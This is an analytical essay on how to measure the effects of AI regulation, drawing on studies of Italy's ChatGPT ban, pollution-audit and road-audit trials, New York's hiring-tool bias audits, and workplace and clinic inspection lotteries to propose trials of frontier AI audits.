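On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded. The order attracted researchers because it was sudden and applied only in Italy. Three studies used difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with those in other EU countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, but each reached a different answer.

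Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They estimated

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + ε_it

where Y_it is 1 if user i published a software release on day t, α_i absorbs fixed differences between users, λ_t absorbs whatever happened everywhere that day, and D_it is 1 for Italians after the ban. Among users who listed an organisation, β was −0.012. The usual chance of a release was 0.024, so releases fell by about half in the first two working days. The effect then faded, and users without an organisation showed none. The ban also had no effect on activities for which ChatGPT is no use, such as adding a member to a project, as parallel trends would predict.

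The same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain and uses broader measures of output. In this version, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban. Experienced programmers showed no overall change, apart from a small decline on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months instead of a few days, and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%.

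The outcomes and time windows differ, so the results don't strictly contradict one another, but a policymaker who had read only one of them would have had the wrong degree of confidence. In all three, only one country had a ban, and data on thousands of users can't fix that weakness. The 2023 paper's standard errors treat users as independent, although anything else that happened in Italy that week would have affected all the Italians together. If a lottery had picked one of the three countries for the ban, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/3. The 2024 paper's result held when each comparison country was dropped in turn, but that check cannot detect a shock specific to Italy.

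Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, made a tighter comparison between Italian financial analysts and foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about it reached both groups. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. A general disturbance in Italy would not easily produce that pattern.

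These studies estimate how much the order harmed people who lost the tool. None of them measured privacy, which was the reason for the order, so they don't show whether it protected anyone.

### Building a comparison from several places

When a rule applies to a single state or country, no one neighbour may be a good match. Synthetic control combines several:

effect in period t = Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt

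Here Y_1t is the outcome in the treated place and Y_jt is the outcome in untreated place j. The weights w_j are zero or positive and add up to 1. The analyst chooses them so that the mixture matches the treated place before the rule. Suppose a state has 8 errors per 10,000 patients, and an equal mixture of two other states, with 10 and 6, has matched it for years. After the rule, the state has 9 and the other two have 13 and 8. The mixture now has 10.5, so the estimated effect is 9 − 10.5 = −1.5 errors per 10,000 patients.

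The assumption is that a mixture which tracked the state before the rule would have kept tracking it if the rule had not been adopted. If the match was poor beforehand, the analyst should stop there. Otherwise, the analyst should repeat the calculation for each untreated place as though it had adopted the rule. If several of them show gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

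Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper used a variant, with a statistical model in place of explicit weights, to test whether Italians evaded the ban, drawing on daily data for 25 EU countries. On the first working day, Italy's index of Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, was 52 points above its predicted level. Use of a hard-to-block route into the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9% over the week. Such evasion means that comparisons of Italian and foreign programmers understate the effect of actually losing ChatGPT. With 25 countries, ranking Italy's gap against the others could not give a p-value below 1/25, or 0.04.

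Researchers studying a state rule for hospitals could build a comparison from dozens of other states in this way. The method would not work for a rule for the largest AI developer if that developer had more users and more incidents than any other, because a weighted average of the smaller developers can't exceed the highest value among them.

### Thresholds with hardly anyone near them

Many AI rules apply only above a certain size. The EU AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. SB 53, as enacted, covers models trained with more than 10^26 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A regression discontinuity study compares outcomes just above and just below such a line:

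effect at the cutoff c = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

X is the quantity the rule is based on, such as computing operations, and Y is the outcome. The first term is the average outcome as X approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the average outcome as X approaches it from below. The method assumes that without the rule the average outcome would not jump at the cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff would then be alike except in whether the rule applies to them.

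In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so crossing the threshold makes a model more likely to be covered but doesn't guarantee it. The analyst therefore divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of models covered, as in a trial that randomizes encouragement. A study at SB 53's revenue threshold would test only the duties added above it, such as publishing a safety framework, because smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents.

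The approach works when there are many cases close to the cutoff. American workplace-safety officials, for example, used to issue press releases about fines above a set amount, which gave researchers plenty of employers on both sides. Frontier AI has few developers, and an analyst who widens the range around the cutoff to include more of them starts comparing different kinds of model. Suppose incidents rise by 2 a year with every tenfold increase in training compute and the rule does nothing. Comparing models trained with 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations would make the rule appear to add 2 incidents a year. Narrowing the range to within 10% of the cutoff would shrink that error to less than 0.2, but the range may contain no models. Analysts can fit a line on each side to correct for the slope, but three or four models per side are too few to estimate that line reliably.

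Companies can also choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. Suppose 20 developers plan training runs close to the cutoff, ten on each side. In each group, five are careful and have 4 incidents a year each, and five are careless and have 10. Suppose again that the rule has no effect. If the five careless developers above the cutoff shrink their runs to escape the rule, the five developers left above it average 4 incidents and the 15 below it average 8. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if the rule prevented 4 incidents per developer a year.

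The standard check is to count cases on each side of the cutoff, since a cluster just below it suggests that companies are avoiding the rule. If each side were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With only four developers, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would arise by chance 63% of the time, so the check is too weak for the small number of developers AI researchers would have to study. Even a sound result would apply only to companies near the cutoff, and the largest developers are far above it.

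### Companies that volunteer

Comparing the companies that signed a voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord, with those that didn't can give a misleading estimate of its effect. An American health programme provides a rare measurement of how large the error can be, because some hospitals were first required to take part and could later choose whether to.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, normally pays separately for each service around a hip or knee replacement. In April 2016 it began requiring hospitals in 67 randomly chosen areas to accept a single sum per patient, while 104 areas kept the old system. Two years later, after members of Congress objected to the requirement, Medicare let hospitals in 33 of the 67 areas leave, and only 73 of the 279 hospitals given that choice stayed.

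Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, compared the hospitals that stayed in the programme once it became voluntary with those that left. While participation was compulsory, the new system cut the cost of care by about $790 per patient, or 3%, with no detectable change in quality. Before the programme began, care had cost $26,146 per patient at the hospitals that later stayed and $27,776 at those that left. The hospitals that stayed could therefore profit from the lump sum without changing anything.

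Someone who saw only the voluntary phase would attribute both differences to the programme. If costs had otherwise stayed at their earlier levels, and the programme saved $791 at the hospitals that stayed, those hospitals would look $1,630 + $791 = $2,421 cheaper than the others, about three times the true effect. Earlier studies of volunteers had often found large savings for the government. The randomized phase showed none, because the lump sums that Medicare paid offset the lower cost of care.

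Difference-in-differences would remove the fixed gap of $1,630, but volunteers may also respond more strongly to a programme than others would. If they do, a study of volunteers overstates what a compulsory rule would achieve. The evidence here for a stronger response is mixed. Hospitals that stayed had cut spending on nursing facilities and similar care by $518 per patient, compared with $176 at those that left, but the two groups' reductions in total cost were statistically indistinguishable.

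AI commitments may likewise attract companies that are already careful. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if companies sign to repair their reputations after an accident. Data on incidents before signing would help distinguish these cases. Following the Medicare sequence would work even better, with the commitments compulsory for a random group of companies before any company can choose whether to sign.

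### Many studies of one event

Good natural experiments are scarce, so researchers reuse the same ones. If a rule affects nothing and S independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^S. For 20 tests that is 64%, whether one researcher runs them all or 20 researchers run one each.

In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested using the SEC's short-selling trial. When tested individually, 219 were statistically significant. Between 21 and 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, depending on the method and the order in which the tests entered the calculation. Heath and colleagues also simulated a rule that truly affected ten of 293 outcomes. Uncorrected testing produced about 25 false discoveries alongside the ten real ones.

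They recommend a higher threshold for statistical significance the more often an event has been studied. The usual 5% threshold corresponds to a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. A new finding should reach about 2.5 if the same event has already yielded five findings, and 3.0 if it has yielded twenty. One way to apply this is to test the outcomes closest to the rule's purpose first, when the threshold is lowest, and more remote consequences later.

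Researchers have already used Italy's ban to study programmers' output, their learning of new languages and analysts' forecasts. The 2023 paper's finding that software releases halved was one of eight estimates in its main comparison, with a t-statistic of about 2.4. Heath and colleagues calculate a cutoff of about 2.7 for eight outcomes, so the finding would not have met it. The start dates of SB 53 and the postponed European duties will attract even more studies. A regulator could limit false positives by keeping a public list of every outcome that researchers have tested against each date, including those that showed no effect.

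## Third-party audits

Every third-party audit depends on six decisions: who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, what standard applies, who reads the report, and what happens to a company that does badly. Laws and voluntary commitments differ on these points. A trial can vary any one of them while holding the others fixed.

| Decision | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
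| Who chooses the auditor | The company | A regulator, by lottery |
| Who pays | The company, at a price it negotiates | A common fund, at a fixed fee |
| What access | Documents the company selects | Internal records, staff interviews and the model itself |
| What standard | The company's own safety policy | A shared external standard |
| Who reads the report | The company's managers | The regulator or the public as well |
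| What follows a bad report | Nothing | A fine, a repeat audit or a halt to sales |

The best evidence on the first two decisions comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a High Court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules included safeguards. For example, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

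In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that auditors and plants told them an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A real audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. The low prices indicate that many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

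Working with the regulator, the researchers randomized 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria in both arms, which left 233 treatment and 240 comparison plants. Comparison plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For treatment plants, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
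- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but got no warning of the visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score auditors' accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged these gaps separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because errors in opposite directions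 cancel out, consistent under-reporting worsens the score more than carelessness does.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of comparison plants, without using the results to judge the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant measured in boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. If plants had been keeping their emissions just within the law, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too.

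Across all pollutants, the auditors of comparison plants reported a compliance rate 28.8 percentage points higher than backchecks showed. At treatment plants the gap was 5.4 points, so the new system removed about four-fifths of the false reporting. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both arms, and these firms reported lower compliance at treatment plants than at comparison plants, so the improvement cannot be explained by better firms joining the new system.

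About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both arms. They included the roughly three in ten plants in each arm that had filed no audit, because the dirtiest plants may be the most likely not to file. Among plants that were not also in a separate trial of extra inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment arm, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated reduction in air pollution was 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

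That result is less secure than the one on reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions in pollution came from plants far over the limit, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. The experiment did not randomize the penalties, so this explanation fits the data but has not been tested. If it is right, honest reports lead a plant to pollute less only when a bad report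 brings a heavy penalty.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial measures only their combined effect. The results would be the same if the backchecks alone produced the whole improvement or if no single change worked without the others. The second explanation is plausible because an auditor who is backchecked but still depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can collect the fee and invent the readings. A regulator who copied only the backchecks would get the full improvement under the first explanation and none under the second.

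Accuracy pay started a year after the rest, which provides some evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to comparison plants when the new pay began. The comparison accounts for anything that changed in both arms at the turn of the year, but not for other changes that affected only the treatment arm. The researchers had also just shown each auditor its accuracy score for the first year, which may have had its own effect.

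Separating the parts takes a factorial trial, which randomizes each one independently. With two parts, such as random assignment and backchecks, a quarter of the plants get both, a quarter get neither, and the other two quarters get one each. Let n be the number of plants and σ² the variance of the outcome. The average effect of one part compares two halves of the sample, and the interaction, the extra effect of having both together, compares all four quarters:

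variance of an average effect = 2 × σ² / (n/2) = 4σ² / n

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ² / (n/4) = 16σ² / n

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many plants as detecting an average effect of the same size. A trial like Gujarat's would need about 1,900 plants instead of 473.

Gujarat revised its audit scheme after the trial to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules. The rules require random assignment of auditors but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits that a project's owner commissions among an auditor's tasks. The Gujarat trial can't show how much random assignment achieves if plants still pay their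 auditors directly, so India made these rules without that information.

### More audits of village roads in Indonesia

Every plant in the Gujarat sample was supposed to have an audit, so the trial compared two ways of organising audits. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) instead tested whether more auditing reduces wrongdoing. The auditors in that study came from a government agency, so it is also evidence on state oversight.

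The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Ordinarily, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told before construction began that their project would certainly be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting. He randomized whole subdistricts because officials might also behave better if they heard that auditors were visiting a neighbouring village.

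Corrupt officials do not record what they steal, so the outcome had to come from the road itself. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points on every road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Other surveys established local prices and wages. The measure of missing money was

log(spending the village reported) − log(spending the engineers estimated)

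which is roughly the percentage gap between the two. Honest builders lose some material too, so Olken had four short test roads built and measured how much disappeared.

In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated effect is 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.058), or 9.1 points (p = 0.034) when culverts, retaining walls and other side projects are included. Comparing villages only within the groups used for the lottery reduces the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points but barely changes the estimate that includes side projects.

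The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their only visit, so the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. An AI trial that counts only the flaws developers fix after an auditor's report would miss this kind of effect.

Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors found a fault in 90% of villages, but usually a procedural one, such as a badly kept ledger, that could not support a prosecution. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check for, so nepotism may have partly replaced theft.

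The effect of an audit can also depend on what other oversight exists. In some villages, Olken had sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this made little difference. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found in *Monitoring Corruption* that public participation substantially reduced missing money in villages without an audit and had no effect in villages with one. AI developers increasingly face several kinds of oversight, so the effect of an audit may depend on which others they already have.

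### New York City's bias audits

New York City was early to require audits of AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category:

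impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio. It sets penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day for breaking its rules on auditing, publication and notice.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology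 office, though it could have.

The Comptroller's review in effect rechecked the city's enforcement. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, the city had caught about 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, because some of the 17 might not legally be violations, or lower, because some violations can't be detected from a published summary.

The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violators, so a small number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers were obeying the law.

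This is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but it does not show whether the law reduced discrimination. The Comptroller examined compliance, which is only the first step toward reducing discrimination, and had no group of similar employers outside the law whose hiring it could compare. An employer can publish a flawless audit of a biased tool and keep using the tool. Another can drop its tool and return to human recruiters, who may discriminate more or less than the software did. Some employers will have decided that the law does not cover their tool, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Weak enforcement also does not prove that the law had no effect, since some employers may have repaired a tool before publishing its audit results.

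New York City could now test whether stricter reviews of employers' hiring tools reduce discrimination. DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The department could introduce these stricter reviews to employers in random order. Researchers could then send employers job applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnicity, and compare the gap in callbacks at employers already under stricter review with the gap at those still waiting. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees, but not on the effects of the audit requirement.

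### Which claims about frontier audits a trial could test

The six companies in the White House accord will hire their own external auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Stan.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels in the most detailed proposal for frontier audits. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier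 AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A trial could test the claims behind several of these ideas.

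| Claim | What the lottery decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors are more truthful if the company does not choose or pay them | Whether the company or a trial office picks and pays the auditor | Flaws found in a backcheck that the auditor left out |
| Waiting periods make auditors stricter | Which auditors accept a two-year ban on other work for the company | The same |
| Deeper access reveals more | Which of two teams gets deeper access to the same product | Confirmed serious flaws that each team finds |
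| Higher assurance levels deserve more confidence | Which level of audit a product gets | How often the auditor's conclusions prove wrong |
| Findings go out of date quickly | How soon a second audit follows the first | Share of the first audit's findings that still hold |

The claim about access is the easiest to test on frontier developers. Two teams can audit the same product at the same time, one with first-level access and one with second-level access, which allows a comparison within each product. Judges who don't know which team reported a flaw decide whether it is real and serious. If each of the six signatories supplied one product and the team with deeper access found more real, serious flaws in all six, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. One opposite result would raise it above 0.05. The teams must not share findings, and the company must not repair anything until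 both have reported.

The same design could test part of the case for internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that in-house teams expose fewer secrets to outsiders than fully outsourced ones but raise more doubts about independence. Giving an in-house team and an outside team identical access to a product, then comparing how many confirmed flaws each reported to the board, would show whether those doubts are justified.

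Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than assurance about a company's governance, and cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit of one model would miss two or three later releases. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Randomizing the interval between audits would show how long each type of finding stays valid.

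Auditor independence is harder to test among frontier AI companies, because a lottery that splits six companies into two arms can't produce a p-value below 0.10. Regulators would have to run the test on the many smaller vendors of AI products and then argue that the result also applies to frontier companies. California's planned registry of AI auditors could provide the pool of auditors for such a lottery.

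Some of the Gujarat evidence applies to AI audits better than the rest. Auditors who rely on a client for future work have the same motive to please it in any industry, and an AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients may have a stronger one. But Duflo and colleagues note that concern for reputation may keep auditors more honest in concentrated markets, although American experience suggests that it isn't enough. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI developer.

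The fall in pollution is much less likely to carry over to a voluntary scheme. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants that later filed audits. An AI company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no comparable penalty, so more truthful audits might have little effect on its behavior.

The village road experiment supports Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to audit whole companies, not only the products they sell. If auditors examine only released models, a developer could move its risk-taking to models it uses internally, much as village officials turned to hiring relatives.

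### Auditing what has no physical measure

In Gujarat, a second person could check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney. AI safety often has no comparable measurement, so it is hard to tell whether an auditor missed anything. This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some parts of an AI audit than to others.

Even the physical measurements were imperfect. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day, and emissions could change in the ten days before a backcheck. The trial still worked because it needed only a second measurement free of the auditor's bias, and random errors in that measurement average out over hundreds of plants.

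Parts of an AI audit can have a second measurement of this kind. Another team can rerun a test, grade a fresh sample of real conversations, or check whether former employees can still reach a model's weights. The second team must collect its own evidence, because if the company gives both teams the same edited logs, both will reach the same wrong conclusion. First-level audits are especially vulnerable to this because they rely heavily on information from the company.

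Other parts of an audit call for judgement, such as whether a company's safety committee has real authority. Sending a second auditor shows whether auditors agree, but they may agree because they share a mistake. In the Indonesian trial, Olken compared the government auditors' checklist scores with engineers' estimates of missing money. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on paperwork had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The auditors' score for the physical quality of the road construction had no clear relationship with missing money. Researchers could test AI governance checklists in the same way if auditors recorded their scores in a standard form and someone outside the company counted later incidents.

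The objection is strongest for claims about rare disasters, or about how a model will act when it has an opportunity that no test offers. A second team can repeat the auditor's tests, but it cannot observe the event the tests are meant to predict. Exercises with planted flaws help only to the extent that they resemble real flaws. A trial of auditor independence could therefore show that randomly assigned auditors report their test results honestly, without showing whether good results mean that a model is safe.

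Duflo and colleagues could use pollution as a surrogate for damage to people's health because other researchers had already linked industrial pollution to illness and lower productivity. No comparable body of research yet links AI auditors' findings to later harm.

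## Government inspections and mandatory safety standards

Government inspectors check sites, and a bad finding can lead to a fine or closure. Several programmes have used a lottery to choose which sites inspectors visit. The studies of workplace safety are especially useful because the researchers could count injuries, the final outcome, instead of relying on what inspectors found.

### Workplace inspections and injuries

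Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that estimates from ordinary comparison groups can be highly inaccurate even after matching or regression. California's safety agency randomly selects some workplaces for inspection, which removes much of this problem.

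Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 2% to 16%, converted from a log scale) and 26% lower injury costs (8% to 40%, also converted). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival. They counted injuries from insurance claims, so the results didn't depend on what employers told the safety agency.

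The study was not quite a randomized trial, despite the word "randomized" in its title. The researchers didn't have the lists from which the agency had drawn its inspections, so they built the comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other traits. Some comparison workplaces may have been drawn for inspection and then skipped by an inspector. For these reasons CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that reviews research, rated the causal evidence only "moderate". It did find that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

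The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept the lists that the California study lacked. Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates each year. Each local office entered the number it could visit, and software drew that many at random. The offices lacked the staff to visit every listed workplace, so those not drawn formed a control group. The study covered 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010.

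Over the inspection year and the next three, workplaces randomly chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. This result comes from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the estimated effect of an actual inspection was a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries.

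The published paper gives a much larger figure. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Yet the estimated effect of being selected for inspection hardly changed. In the paper's appendix, it is about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

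Most of the difference comes from control workplaces that OSHA inspected later. Averaged over the five years, about 65% of the drawn workplaces had had an inspection under the programme, and so had 15% of the others. Dividing the effect of being drawn by that gap gives

3.5% / (0.65 − 0.15) = 7%

The 4% figure divides by 0.8 instead, as if OSHA had never inspected a control workplace.

Like the California study, the federal study found that inspections reduce injuries, and its adjusted estimate of 9% is about the same size. The statistical evidence is modest, since the p-value falls only to about 0.04 in the five-year analysis. A regression discontinuity check supports the finding. OSHA was about 30 percentage points more likely to inspect workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on a list. A year later, these workplaces had 7% fewer serious injuries than those just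 below the cutoff (p = 0.02).

Employers reported the injuries in the federal study themselves, so an inspection could have changed their record-keeping as well as their safety. When Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had cited for poor records, the estimated effect of being drawn for inspection rose slightly, to 4%. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in injuries.

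The threat of an inspection had no detectable effect. Workplaces just above a cutoff that weren't inspected had no fewer injuries than those just below it. In the Indonesian road experiment, by contrast, the threat of an audit seems to have produced the whole effect, probably because the villages knew an audit was coming, while OSHA didn't tell employers they were on a list until an inspector arrived. An AI inspectorate that wants to deter violations would have to tell companies how likely a visit is.

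Even by the smaller estimate, the programme appears to have been worth its cost to the government. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the cost to society of one serious injury at about $53,500 in 2018 prices. Preventing 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, although employers' spending on repairs would offset some of that.

### Random inspections and chosen ones

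Gujarat's pollution regulator tested extra inspections at the same time as the new audit system, in a sample of 960 plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a lottery put 481 plants in the treatment group. Each was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

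The treatment at least doubled the rate of inspection, but in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that plants only slightly increased their compliance. The researchers suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator chose itself. The audit trial had shown that the regulator rarely imposed heavy penalties on anyone but extreme violators, so many of the extra visits probably posed little threat.

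Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion. In the model, the regulator has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. The researchers estimate that a regulator free to choose would inspect half of the plants less than once a year and the dirtiest up to ten times. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

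That comparison depends on the model, since the trial did not randomly assign plants to chosen or random inspections. The model also assumes that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution, so it can't show what would happen if inspectors used their discretion to protect their friends. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution, so better information could have improved its choices further.

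Johnson and colleagues used data from the OSHA lottery to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces with the highest predictions. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well, and that rule is easier to explain to an employer.

A trial that draws sites at random from a whole industry may thus seriously understate what an inspectorate achieves when it picks its own targets. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing within the inspectors' list of targets. Suppose an AI inspectorate has the staff to visit 40 hospitals that use diagnostic software. Its inspectors list the 80 that worry them most, and a lottery picks 40 of those to visit. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of targeted inspections without a statistical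 model, but it leaves 40 worrying hospitals unvisited during the trial.

### A minimum standard for Kenyan clinics

Kenya randomized enforcement of a new standard. In 2016 the government adopted a 471-item patient-safety checklist for public and private health facilities. Before then, inspectors had visited only about 4% of facilities a year. Under the new rules, inspectors recommended immediate closure for a facility that scored below about 10% or had no valid licence. A licensed facility that scored above that but no higher than 60% had three or six months to improve before the next visit, and could face closure if it was still in the same category at the third inspection.

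In *Randomized Regulation* (2022), Bedoya, Das and Dolinger grouped all 1,348 facilities in three counties into 273 local markets. Each market had a radius of at most 4 kilometres, because 73% of patients lived within that distance of the facility they used. A lottery assigned 186 markets to the new inspections, which ran for 13 months, and left 87 under the old system.

The researchers randomized by market rather than by clinic to limit interference between clinics. If inspectors closed a clinic and its patients went to an uninspected one next door, comparing the two clinics would make it look as if inspections had reduced use, even though total use had not changed.

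Closures also distort comparisons of quality. If two inspected clinics score 20 and 50 and the first closes, the average score of the open clinics rises from 35 to 50 although neither clinic has improved. The increase is not evidence that inspections improve individual clinics, but it does reflect a real change in the care available in the market. Bedoya and colleagues compared every facility open in each market at the end, so they could include closures and new entrants in the effect of the rule. About 16% of the facilities had closed by then.

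A survey team separate from the inspectors measured the outcomes three to eight months after inspections ended.

| Outcome | Effect of the new inspections |
|---|---|
| Safety score, all facilities | Up 5.2 points, from an average of 35.5 in comparison markets |
| Safety score by owner | Up 6.3 points in private facilities and 2.8 in public ones |
| Closures | Unlicensed private clinics 8.9 percentage points more likely to close |
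| Patient visits | Up 19% at public facilities, with no detectable change in total use |
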